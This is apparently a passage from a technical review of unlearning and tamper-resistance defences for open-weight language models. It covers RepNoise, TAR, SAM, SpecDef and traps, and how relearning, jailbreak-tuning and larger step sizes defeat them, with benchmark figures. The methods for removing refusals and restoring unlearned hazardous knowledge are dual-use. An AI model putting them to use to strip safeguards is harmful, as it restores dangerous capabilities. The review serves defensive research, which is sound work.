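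They measure benchmark scores on the forget set at 16 points along the path and report barriers as the worse-endpoint excess of those scores rather than of a loss.

When the two models differed only in their random seeds, the maximum barrier was 3.0. It was 8.8 when only one model was trained with curriculum learning, which presents the examples in a planned order. It was 8.1 when one was trained with an ordinary optimizer and the other with a second-order optimizer, which also accounts for curvature. The barrier was 2.2 when both were trained with curriculum learning and 1.2 when both were trained with second-order optimization. Cheng and Amiri concluded that changing the training method can lead unlearning into a different basin.

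The pattern is suggestive, but the numbers combine several benchmark scores and have no simple unit. Barriers also varied greatly with the size of the model and of the forget set, as these maximum barriers show:

| Share of data to forget | 1 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

The smallest model has a barrier of 18.1, more than twice the barrier of 8.8 between training methods, so a value near 8 does not reliably indicate separate basins.

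Barriers shrank as models grew, but Cheng and Amiri report that unlearning also worked less well in the larger models. If both endpoints retain much of the material that unlearning was meant to remove, a mixture of them has little room to score higher on it. The barrier of 0.0 may therefore reflect failed unlearning as much as a smooth loss landscape.

Models along a low-barrier path could also differ from one another. On one path between two models that had unlearned news articles, scores for remembering the articles barely changed, but a measure of how much the models leaked about their training data swung between −100 and +100.

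### From the original to the unlearned model

To see what separates an unlearned model from the original, rather than from other unlearned models, Cheng and Amiri interpolated linearly from the original model to the unlearned one. The interpolated models behaved much like the original for a large part of the path, and strong forgetting appeared only past some threshold. The ability to repeat the removed text word for word faded before the ability to answer questions about it. Cheng and Amiri describe this order as "suppress first, unlearn later".

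Where the threshold lies close to the unlearned model, a short move back along the line would restore much of the knowledge. This would help explain why relearning is so fast without assuming a loss barrier. However, the curves show benchmark scores, which can change suddenly while the loss changes smoothly, as can also happen with refusals.

They also interpolated between unlearned models and models retrained without the forget set. Only negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains on the unwanted answers as examples of what not to write, produced models smoothly connected to the retrained ones on measures of forgetting. Cheng and Amiri inferred that NPO shares mechanisms with retraining and that the other methods don't. Lubana's argument gives weaker support to the inference about NPO, because models with different mechanisms can also be connected.

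A relearning test gives more reason for doubt. The team used NPO to remove knowledge measured by the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and then fine-tuned the model on general Wikipedia text. The removed knowledge quickly returned, even though NPO had connected smoothly to retraining in the other experiment.

Cheng and Amiri averaged the weights of two unlearned models and three models from the path between them. The averaged model was markedly more resistant to the same fine-tuning, which they attribute to a smoother loss landscape. Before relearning, its accuracy on the forget set was 21.5%, compared with 24.1% for ordinary NPO and 63.7% before unlearning. Guessing among four answers gives 25%, so the averaged model had not clearly forgotten more than the ordinary NPO model at the outset.

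### Flatness as a rival explanation

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, had already made smoothness the aim of training. They treat relearning as a small change δ to the weights that undoes the forgetting as far as possible, and train the model to withstand the worst such change:

minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_f(θ + δ), plus λ·L_r(θ)

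L_f is the forgetting objective, which is low when the model does badly on the forget set. L_r is the loss on retained data, λ sets its weight, and ρ limits the size of the change. This is an application of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique that other researchers developed to help models perform well on new data. For small ρ, the worst change points along the gradient, and the first term becomes approximately

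L_f(θ) + ρ·‖∇L_f(θ)‖

Training therefore favours weights where forgetting is strong and the slope that would undo it is gentle.

Fan and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open-weight chat model, with WMDP's biology questions. They also tried other ways of smoothing, including adding random noise during training and averaging the weights from successive stages of the run. They reported one minus accuracy. The table converts this back to accuracy, so lower numbers in the table mean better unlearning.

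| Unlearning method | Before relearning | 20 examples, one pass | 60 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO with random noise | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% |

All four models looked equally good before relearning. SAM considerably slowed the return of the knowledge when there were few examples, but 60 examples still brought accuracy to 55%. Weight averaging helped almost as much as SAM at 20 examples but very little at 60, which is a reason to test Cheng and Amiri's averaged models against stronger relearning. Adding SAM lowered general knowledge only slightly, from 44% on MMLU with plain NPO to 42%. Another unlearning method kept 57%, so NPO itself reduced general knowledge much more than SAM did.

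Flatness explains how relearning can be slow even without a loss barrier. If the loss slopes gently away from the unlearned model, each step of relearning has little effect, even though the loss falls all the way. In plots along two random directions, the loss on the forget set formed a sharp peak around the ordinary NPO model and a smoother shape around the others. The experiments on safety basins showed that random directions are a poor guide to the direction relearning takes, so the relearning results are better evidence than the plots.

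The radius ρ also limits how much protection flatness can guarantee. Fan and colleagues used 0.01, and found that 0.001 gave little protection while 0.1 interfered with unlearning. Chen's adversarial fine-tuning run moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights by about 27. Relearning on a model of similar size therefore probably leaves the region that SAM flattened almost immediately, and any protection beyond that region is a side effect that has to be measured.

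Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, show mathematically how relearning can be slow without a barrier. Their *relearning convergence delay* adds up the excess loss on the forget set over the whole relearning run, so a model that relearns slowly scores higher. For gradient descent on a convex loss with a suitable step size, they prove that

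delay ≤ κ·(L_start − L_end)

where κ, the condition number, is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. Each step removes at least a fraction 1/κ of the remaining excess. With an excess of 2 and κ = 100, the delay can be as high as 200. A convex loss has no barriers at all, so a long delay does not imply one. The result is an upper limit, though, and a high κ does not guarantee slow relearning.

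Tran and Woo tried to raise κ by repeatedly shrinking the weights and mixing in random noise, much as Weight Distortion does once. This slowed relearning in image classifiers but sped it up in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. There, adding noise and explicitly training the model to do badly on the forget set lowered the delay from 538 to 517 for one unlearning method and from 530 to 507 for another. They suggest the optimizer was responsible, since they had to use Adam, which rescales each weight's step, instead of plain gradient descent. Methods that work on small classifiers can fail on larger models of a different kind.

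The flatness and distance explanations are compatible, because SAM may also move the weights further or overwrite different ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* proposes another explanation, based on a model's internal responses. Ordinary unlearning and SAM mainly separate forgotten from retained material along the directions in which those responses vary most, and relearning easily reverses these changes. Changes along minor directions, where the responses vary less, mostly survive. A method that used the minor directions led to lower accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after relearning. Flatness remains popular, and *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies SAM to models that process both images and text.

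### Missing knowledge and refused knowledge

A model that refuses a dangerous request usually still has the knowledge to answer it, so harmful fine-tuning only has to change when the model uses that knowledge. This is why ten examples were enough in Qi's experiments. If a model has been retrained without the knowledge, anyone who wants it back has to supply the information.

The unlearning methods that failed resemble refusals more than retraining. SCRUB changed the classifier's answers but left the memory in place. Fan and colleagues found something similar in language models when they compared the next-word probabilities of the original and the NPO model under a jailbreak. The two models differed little over the first few words of an answer, and researchers have described the same weakness in safety tuning. Smoothing increased this early difference, and two of the smoothed models remained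 unlearned under the jailbreak. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) also states that a few steps of fine-tuning can remove both refusals and unlearning.

Weight distances also suggest that chat tuning should be easy to reverse. In Chen's measurements, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the pretrained model than to any of its own fine-tuned versions, and Siddiqui's rule links such small changes to easy reversal. However, the rule comes from small image classifiers, which differ from language models in at least one relevant way. Rounding the weights to fewer bits can restore unlearned knowledge in language models, but it did not do so in Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers. They suspect that unlearning changes each weight of a large model so little that rounding erases the change.

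The successful methods are harder to transfer to chat models. Weight Distortion damages the whole network and then rebuilds its general skill from the retained pictures, which don't contain the memorised aeroplanes. If a developer damaged a chat model in the same way and retrained it on general text and refusals, the text would teach it much of the chemistry, biology or programming that harmful answers use. The new model could be far from the old one, with a high loss barrier between them, and still need only a few examples to start complying with harmful requests.

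Siddiqui and colleagues chose to study the unlearning of individual pictures partly because knowledge in language models is harder to divide cleanly. Forbidden biology is hard to separate from permissible biology, and a model can infer facts that no single training example contained. The closest equivalent of their retrained model is a language model whose developer filtered dangerous material out of the data before training. Such a model is safer because it lacks the information, whether or not a loss barrier separates it from a model that has it.

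## Training methods that try to obstruct harmful fine-tuning

Some researchers try to change how a finished model responds to further training, so that harmful fine-tuning fails or takes too long to be worthwhile. They often call this *immunization*. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, by contrast, makes harmful fine-tuning less useful but no harder to do. If anyone has deliberately built a loss barrier around refusals, the evidence should be in the immunization research.

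### Four conditions for a defence

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, judge a defence by four conditions:

- *Resistance*: harmful fine-tuning should need as many steps as possible before the model's harmfulness passes a threshold that the developer has chosen.
- *Stability*: before any attack, the defended model should do about as well on harmless tasks as the original.
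- *Generalization*: the defence should hold against harmful examples that the developer did not use to build it.
- *Trainability*: harmless fine-tuning should work about as well, and take about as many steps, as it did before.

If g is the measure of harmfulness, φ the threshold and θₜ the weights after t steps, resistance is the smallest t for which

g(θₜ) > φ

The other conditions rule out trivial ways to resist harmful fine-tuning. For example, a network with random weights resists it for a while but fails the stability condition.

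Resistance measures how many fine-tuning steps an attack takes. It does not measure how the loss changes during those steps, so a long, gentle slope can score as well as a barrier if the attacker runs out of time or money.

### RepNoise and the information behind harmful answers

The defence in the same paper, RepNoise, targets the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes a text. It minimises

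L = L_harmless + α·L_noise − β·L_harmful

The first term preserves ordinary abilities, and the last raises the loss on harmful answers. The middle term pushes the representations of harmful text towards random noise. Rosati and colleagues added it because a model can raise its loss on harmful answers by changing mainly its last layers. The earlier layers then still hold the information needed to produce harmful answers, and fine-tuning soon recovers it.

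The RepNoise paper tested its defence on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples and three learning rates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the undefended model's harmfulness rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Without the noise term, harmfulness reached 0.70 or more in four of the six runs. Extra training on refusals gave no protection. The defence depended on changing the early layers. When the first ten were frozen during the defence, harmfulness after one of the weaker attacks was 0.73 instead of 0.08.

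RepNoise also did well on stability and trainability. MMLU accuracy fell by only one point, and the model learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the original did. The defence generalized less well. It held against attacks using categories of harm left out of the defence data, but it could fail against harmful questions from a different dataset. Rosati and colleagues also report that larger steps and more data can defeat it.

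In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a RepNoise version of Llama 2 on 500 harmful examples and recorded its loss on harmful answers. The loss started higher than the undefended model's but fell just as readily, so RepNoise had raised the initial loss without creating a barrier. After 400 steps, the two models' losses were about level.

### TAR and simulated tampering

TAR (tampering attack resistance), the method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trains a model against simulated attacks. At each stage the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for up to 64 steps, measures how well the safeguard has survived, and adjusts the original weights so that it survives better next time. The objective is

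λ_TR · average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where L_TR is low if the safeguard still works after the attack and L_retain preserves general abilities.

The method's results depend heavily on the choice of L_TR. When the team rewarded a high loss on dangerous text after the attack, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the attacker's first steps, but it soon fell again. This created a kind of barrier that hardly delayed the attack. The team got better results by rewarding high entropy, where the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. For Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a perfectly even spread gives a loss of about 11.8. The aim was to keep the attacker's loss flat and high for the whole run instead of only raising its starting point.

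In one test against a biology safeguard, the attacker's loss levelled off after about 200 steps and stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps. With an ordinary unlearning method, the loss fell so far that the model recovered the knowledge in under 20 steps. Simulating longer attacks during training made the plateau last longer. When the 1,000-step attack was repeated with the data in five different orders, the plateau held for 500 steps every time but became unreliable after that. Independent stress tests had already found this weakness.

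The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. The TAR version scored 28.1% before tampering and averaged 35.2% after 26 different attacks, compared with 61% to 66% for four other defences. TAR also lowered general-knowledge accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7%. A weaker setting of TAR kept general-knowledge accuracy at 62.5%, but biology accuracy rose to 39.9% after the attacks.

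TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five kinds of harmful fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. (The TAR figure is from the paper's table; its text gives 61.7%.) The TAR model's conversation score also dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. For refusals, the team used a different L_TR, which rewards the model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after the attack. This need not flatten the attacker's loss, so TAR's plateau is evidence about removed knowledge rather than refusals.

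The protection also depends on which attacks the developer simulates. One type of attack raised biology accuracy to 58.7% before the team added it to the simulations, and to only 29.7% afterward.

### The same defences at larger step sizes

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retested ten earlier defences, including TAR and RepNoise, at five step sizes. They trained each model on biology text until its accuracy passed 60%, the model broke down, or the run reached 510 steps. The table shows four of the models at three of those step sizes.

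| Model | Accuracy at start | Smallest step size | Five times larger | Thirty times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama 3.1 | 48.2% | 60.7% after 93 steps | 65.1% after 30 | 60.9% after 10 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 | 60.9% after 126 | 61.8% after 66 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% after 510 | 62.9% after 40 | 65.0% after 33 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% after 510 | 60.5% after 73 | 65.1% after 63 |

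TAR seemed to resist fine-tuning almost completely at the smallest step size, but at each of the other four, its accuracy ended above 60%. The runs stopped soon after passing that mark, so they show that the knowledge came back but not how high accuracy would have risen. TAR still gave some protection, since at the second step size it needed about four times as many steps as the undefended model to get there.

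This is how one would expect a plateau to behave. In plain gradient descent, each step moves the weights by the step size η times the slope s, so crossing a plateau of width D takes about

D / (η·s) steps

With D = 1, s = 0.01 and η = 0.1, crossing the plateau takes 1,000 steps. Making η ten times larger cuts this to 100. The plateau slows fine-tuning but isn't a barrier, because the loss never has to rise along the way. The table alone doesn't rule out a barrier, since a large step can jump over a narrow one. But the defences were not designed to create a barrier, and the plateau is enough to explain the results.

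### Traps for the optimizer

Trap methods aim for something worse than a delay. Yi and colleagues argue that removing only harmful knowledge is futile because a capable model can quickly learn it again. Their method, CTRAP (short for "collapse trap"), tries to make the whole model break down when someone trains it on harmful data. During safety tuning, it minimises

ℓ(θ; safe and helpful answers) + λ·ℓ_collapse(θ − α·∇ℓ(θ; harmful answers); general text)

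The expression θ − α·∇ℓ gives the model's weights after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning. The collapse loss is the average of −log p(e), where e is a fixed token such as "error", so it is lowest for a model that writes "error" whatever the context. The goal of training is a model that works normally but collapses into this behavior after one harmful step.

In the published curves, the loss on harmful answers falls during harmful fine-tuning, so the trap is not a barrier in that loss. The collapse loss rises during harmful fine-tuning and stays stable during harmless training. Yi and colleagues interpret the rise as the trap being triggered, but by their own formula it means that the model is becoming less likely to write "error", so the plot may have the opposite sign. A model that writes only "error" also predicts harmful answers very badly, so the fine-tuning that triggers the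 collapse also pushes against it. The trap works only if later training steps don't repair the damage done by the first ones.

Yi and colleagues built CTRAP for fine-tuning services, where the company chooses the step size and the number of steps. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) develops a similar mechanism, following an idea Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed for smaller language models.

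*Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* comes closer to creating a barrier in the strict sense. Its method aims to hold harmful fine-tuning in a minimum where the loss on the harmful task is still high, so that the optimizer would have to climb to get out. The training objective limits how much the harmful loss can fall over several steps, and by the paper's own measure, the method resists harmful training better than methods based on curvature alone. But a gentle downward slope could satisfy this objective as well as a true minimum. Showing that the optimizer is trapped would require evidence that the harmful loss rises in every direction leading out.

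### Three ways to slow training

Rosati and colleagues doubt that this kind of trap can protect a model. Their 2026 paper treats immunization as an attempt to increase the number of training steps that harmful fine-tuning requires, and uses optimization theory to identify three ways to do this: bad minima, greater distance and higher curvature.

They reject bad minima for three reasons. Mathematical models of deep networks suggest that minima with a high loss are rare and may not always exist. Finding one is computationally intractable even when one exists. And an optimizer that adds random noise to its steps can escape it. The first two arguments concern typical networks and worst-case problems, so they make it unlikely that someone could build a bad minimum deliberately, but they don't prove it impossible. TAR's early failure also suggests that this is unlikely, since training that rewarded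 a high loss raised the loss only briefly.

In their view, moving the weights further from harmful solutions works no better. Fine-tuning usually ends close to where it began because a pretrained model is already near good solutions for many tasks, and methods that try to increase the distance to harmful ones have not worked. Weight-distance methods did slow relearning in small image classifiers, but they required rebuilding much of the network.

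That leaves curvature. Gradient descent becomes unstable if its step size exceeds 2/L, where L is the highest curvature in any direction. A single very steep direction therefore forces small steps in all the others. Take a loss with two weights:

½·(c·x² + y²)

With c = 100, a step size of 0.01 is safe, and y shrinks by 1% per step, so halving it takes 69 steps. With c = 10,000, the safe step size is 0.0001, and halving y takes about 6,900 steps. The second run takes a hundred times as long even though the loss is a simple bowl with no barrier and falls at every step in both cases.

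### How SpecDef raises curvature

A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are the stretching factors. Rosati and colleagues prove that the highest curvature of the loss is at least

σ(A)·σ₁(B)·σ(C)·cos θ₁·cos θ₂

Here σ₁(B) is the largest singular value of one weight matrix B, and σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of factors from the rest of the network. The cosines measure how well the stretched directions line up. This lower limit on the curvature grows in proportion to σ₁(B), but it is close to zero and guarantees little when the directions are nearly perpendicular.

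SpecDef (spectral deformation) multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a constant and adds an extra layer beside each matrix to cancel the effect, so the network as a whole still computes the same function. On Llama-3.1-8B, enlarging the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers changed scores on general benchmarks by no more than one point, even when the multiplier was a billion. The procedure needs no training, and treating ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

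With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to restore biology knowledge broke the model within about ten steps, at all five step sizes. Rosati and colleagues count a model as broken when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, has doubled. Harmful fine-tuning was harder to stop. At the same multiplier, some models became harmful before they broke, and it took a multiplier of a million to make every run fail.

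SpecDef gives strong resistance and near-perfect stability, but it fails the trainability condition completely. It also blocks harmless training, because the steep directions affect every training loss.

### Curvature depends on how the weights are written

SpecDef works because the same function can have very different curvature when different weights express it. Suppose that a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and that the right answer is the input itself. For an input of 1, the loss is

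½·(a·b − 1)²

The weights a = b = 1 give a loss of 0, and so do a = 100 and b = 0.01. The highest curvature at any zero-loss point is a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair of weights and about 10,000 for the second. The largest stable step size therefore drops from 1 to 0.0002, even though the two networks give the same output for every input.

Whether a model sits in a sharp or flat region therefore depends partly on how its weights are scaled. Noise of 0.1 on each weight barely affects the first network but ruins the second, because b is only 0.01. This also applies to the safety basins. Peng's layer-by-layer rescaling corrects for this kind of difference, but Chen's unscaled noise does not. The same caution applies to the idea that flatness makes unlearning last.

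SpecDef's rewriting of the weights can't create a loss barrier around the harmful model. Every path through the original weight space has a counterpart in the rewritten one, with the same loss at every point. If the loss on harmful answers falls steadily as someone fine-tunes the original model, a path with the same steady fall still exists after SpecDef. Ordinary training fails to follow that path because steps small enough to be stable are too small to make progress.

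*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests, mostly on image models, in which immunization often weakened when the attacker's data, training settings or parameterization of the same function differed from what the defender had assumed.

### The limit theorem

Rosati and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions about the data and the other parts of the network, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without bound. They then prove that an adversary who understands their defence can restore fast training with computation that grows linearly with model size.

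The defender is at a disadvantage because the model size needed to undo a multiplier grows roughly with the multiplier's logarithm. In a test on a model with 360 million weights, undoing multipliers of 100,000, 1 million and 10 million took models about 4, 6 and 10 times as large as the defended one. The size grew somewhat faster than logarithmically, but a hundredfold increase in the multiplier still raised it only 2.5 times.

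This added difficulty might deter someone with little computing power or expertise. Rosati and colleagues therefore claim benefits mainly for *safety*, where nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, rather than for *security* against deliberate attacks. For example, SpecDef could keep a user from accidentally removing a model's refusals, but only by blocking the harmless training that the user wanted. This makes it an awkward remedy until someone can confine its effect to harmful data.

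The theorem's scope is less clear. Rosati and colleagues state that it applies to any method that works by prolonging harmful training, but they found no inflated singular values in TAR, RepNoise or the other earlier defences, whose weight matrices closely resembled those of the original model. These methods seem to work through directions in which the harmful loss is unusually flat. The theorem concerns high curvature, so it doesn't directly cover them, although they found in further tests that this kind of flatness is fragile too.

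### Obstructing only harmful training

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) had already tried to confine the effect to harmful data, by giving the harmful task a high condition number (the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest) without doing the same to the original task. For linear models, the paper finds that success depends on the angle between the main directions of variation in the harmful data and those in the pretraining data. If these directions coincide, the method can do little to make the harmful task hard while keeping the original task easy. Ponkshe found a similar problem in language models, where useful and harmful training relied on the same sensitive directions.

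As with Tran and Woo's bound on relearning, a high condition number doesn't guarantee slow training. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, therefore combine high curvature with a plateau. Their method, BECON, penalises the amount by which one short step of harmful training would lower the harmful loss:

L_harmful(θ) − L_harmful(θ after a step of length ρ) ≈ ρ·‖∇L_harmful(θ)‖

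A small value means a gentle slope at the starting point. BECON is also designed to widen the gap between the largest and smallest curvature, which it estimates from the squared slopes for small groups of harmful examples because this takes little compute. The two aims partly conflict, because one term reduces the average slope while another increases the slope for the group where it is steepest.

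The curvature terms and the plateau term still work better together in a simulated fine-tuning service. When 20% of a customer's mathematics examples were harmful, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 23.9% of the time after training. The curvature terms alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4% and the two together to 3.7%.

The open-weight tests are more sobering. Nguyen and colleagues trained three defended versions of Llama 2 on purely harmful data and measured the share of harmful answers:

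| Passes through the data | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

BECON was far ahead at first, fell behind RepNoise at 20 passes, and ended within a few points of both competing methods. The results converged similarly with larger step sizes. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it". BECON also reduced accuracy on a set of school science questions from 76.3% to 71.7%.

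BECON did better at protecting unlearned knowledge. After relearning on 60 examples, a model unlearned with NPO answered 63% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. With BECON added, it answered 36% correctly. In a similar test, the figure for Fan's flattening method was 55%. As with TAR, delaying the return of removed knowledge seems easier than delaying the loss of refusals.

### The case for starting in pretraining

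All these methods modify a model that has already finished pretraining. The position paper *Foundational Models Must Be Designed To Yield Safer Loss Landscapes* argues that this is too late. Because a little harmful data can easily undo safety tuning, it proposes that developers build resistance to harmful fine-tuning during pretraining, by combining loss landscape design with self-destruction and constrained optimization, while keeping useful fine-tuning possible.

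Chen suspected that noise-tolerant training would have to begin in pretraining, which gives this view some support. But the limit theorem applies to the published weights, however they were produced, so high curvature built in from the start would have the same weakness. Useful and harmful training may also still share their sensitive directions.

In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to shape the loss landscape during pretraining. They ran 500 warm-up steps to find the 70% of weights with the largest gradients, then trained only those weights and froze the other 30%. The developer publishes all the weights but keeps the list of trained ones (the mask) secret. Anyone who fine-tunes the model without the mask also changes the frozen weights. The trained weights have adapted to the frozen ones, so this should disrupt what the model has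 learned.

The paper argues that a small step of such fine-tuning raises the pretraining loss, on average, by at least c·η², where c is a positive constant and η is the step size. The proof sketch has a gap, because the frozen weights have not been optimised and changing them may still reduce the pretraining loss. A step could then lower the loss by an amount proportional to η, which outweighs the η² term when η is small.

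In experiments, the mask had a moderate effect. The team pretrained two versions of a 1.1-billion-weight model, one with the mask and one without, and fine-tuned both on ordinary language tasks. After full fine-tuning, the normal version scored 83.1% and the masked one 76.0% at judging the sentiment of film reviews. At judging whether a sentence answers a question, they scored 79.4% and 63.8%. Before fine-tuning, both versions had scored about 50% on both tasks, which is no better than guessing. The masked model therefore still learned, but less well than the normal one, and we can't tell from these two tasks whether masking harmed its original abilities.

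Wang and colleagues treat the loss of trainability as the purpose of the method. A developer could give trusted users the mask so that they train only the intended weights, although this recovers just part of the lost performance. The arrangement would work only if everyone with the mask kept it secret.

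## What open-weight developers can test and promise

A developer can't recall open weights, so any claim about a model's safeguards has to hold for versions that other people make after release. Researchers call a change to a model's weights or internal states *tampering* if it weakens the model's safeguards, even unintentionally. A developer can test how well a model resists tampering, or assume that tampering will succeed and test what the altered model can do. The second approach has become more common among the few developers that report such tests, partly because resistance tests have often made defences look stronger than they were.

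### Durability claims that failed on retesting

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-ran the published tests of RepNoise and TAR on the defended models the original teams had released. They mostly used the kinds of fine-tuning that those teams claimed their defenses could resist.

The original RepNoise test fed the training examples to the model in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and repeated each run five times. At two step sizes, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2. TAR had lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. In each of three attacks from the TAR paper, the most successful of five repeats raised accuracy above 60%.

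A single run, or an average over several, can hide such failures. If an attack works one time in five, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

The question format also affected the scores. The first public version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP in the standard format. When the team put the same questions in the model's chat format and graded its full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. A corrected version no longer had this problem, but it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. It solved 4.8% of school word problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model, and it complied with more harmful requests outside biology.

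The loss curves showed that part of TAR's apparent resistance came from unstable training during the attacks. In some attacks, extremely large gradients made the loss jump in the first few steps, and the resulting updates probably damaged the model. With steadier training, the jump largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero. Someone who saw only the original curve could have mistaken the jump for a loss barrier.

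Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like the burglary ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

### TamperBench

Later evaluations adopted repeated attacks, searches over training settings and checks for side effects. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) combined these in a public toolkit. Its main experiment covered 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks.

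The nine kinds of tampering included harmless fine-tuning, harmful fine-tuning, jailbreak-tuning (which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak techniques) and changes to the model's internal states while it runs. The team measured harm with StrongREJECT, which gives each answer to a dangerous request a score from 0 to 1 based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is.

A model that has stopped refusing but can no longer reason is less useful to an attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also tested each altered model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They ran 40 trials for each combination of model and tampering, and reported the highest harm score among trials that kept at least 90% of the original MMLU-Pro score. Without this condition, the search could select badly damaged models, such as a Qwen3-8B model whose accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

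The usefulness check is approximate because it relies on 560 questions. An accuracy of 45% has a standard error of about two percentage points, while the largest permitted drop is 4.5 points. But when the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

Every model's worst harm score was above 0.74. Averaged over all 21 models, the forms of harmful fine-tuning and jailbreak-tuning produced scores between 0.76 and 0.84. Changes to internal states had a milder effect on the models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Harmless fine-tuning also raised harm scores, but less than deliberate attacks did.

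No model family was clearly the most resistant to the malicious attacks. Across those attacks, the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had nearly identical average harm scores, from 0.82 to 0.85. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 in its chat version and 0.84 in its pretrained version. In the Llama 3 family, the chat versions scored higher, apparently because they wrote better answers once they complied. A higher harm score can therefore reflect greater ability rather than weaker refusals.

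Of the five defended models, TAR showed the clearest improvement, with a worst score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But before any tampering it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, so some of its apparent safety may come from poorer answers. CRL, which disrupts a model's internal responses to harmful text, lowered the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change the average after malicious attacks.

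Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. The defences did better against a milder attack with fewer steps and mostly harmless data. With tuned settings, the Booster defence cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could still protect a user who fine-tunes carelessly.

Larger models fared no better in a smaller experiment. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and its 8-billion-weight counterpart scored 0.83. Qwen3 scored 0.86 with 32 billion weights and 0.81 with 8 billion. Chen and colleagues had inferred from larger models' wider safety basins that they would be more robust to fine-tuning. These results don't support that inference, although the larger models may have scored higher partly because their answers were better.

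TamperBench measures how harmful a model can become, but not directly how much work that takes. *TamperTest* tracks safety and ability throughout a fine-tuning run and combines them into one score. Measuring effort matters because defence papers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that the best methods resisted only several hundred when other researchers tested them.

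### Filtering the pretraining data

Removing a model's refusals gives access to knowledge the model already has, so a developer can make removing them less useful by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens.

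They tried to remove biology knowledge that could help someone develop a weapon, and used WMDP questions as a safer stand-in for that knowledge. Their stricter filter discarded documents with at least two terms from a list of specialist words. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version added a second step in the final stage, using a trained classifier to recover harmless documents, and removed only 4.96% of the documents there. The two-step filter used less than 1% as much computation as training, and the team saw no loss of ability outside biology.

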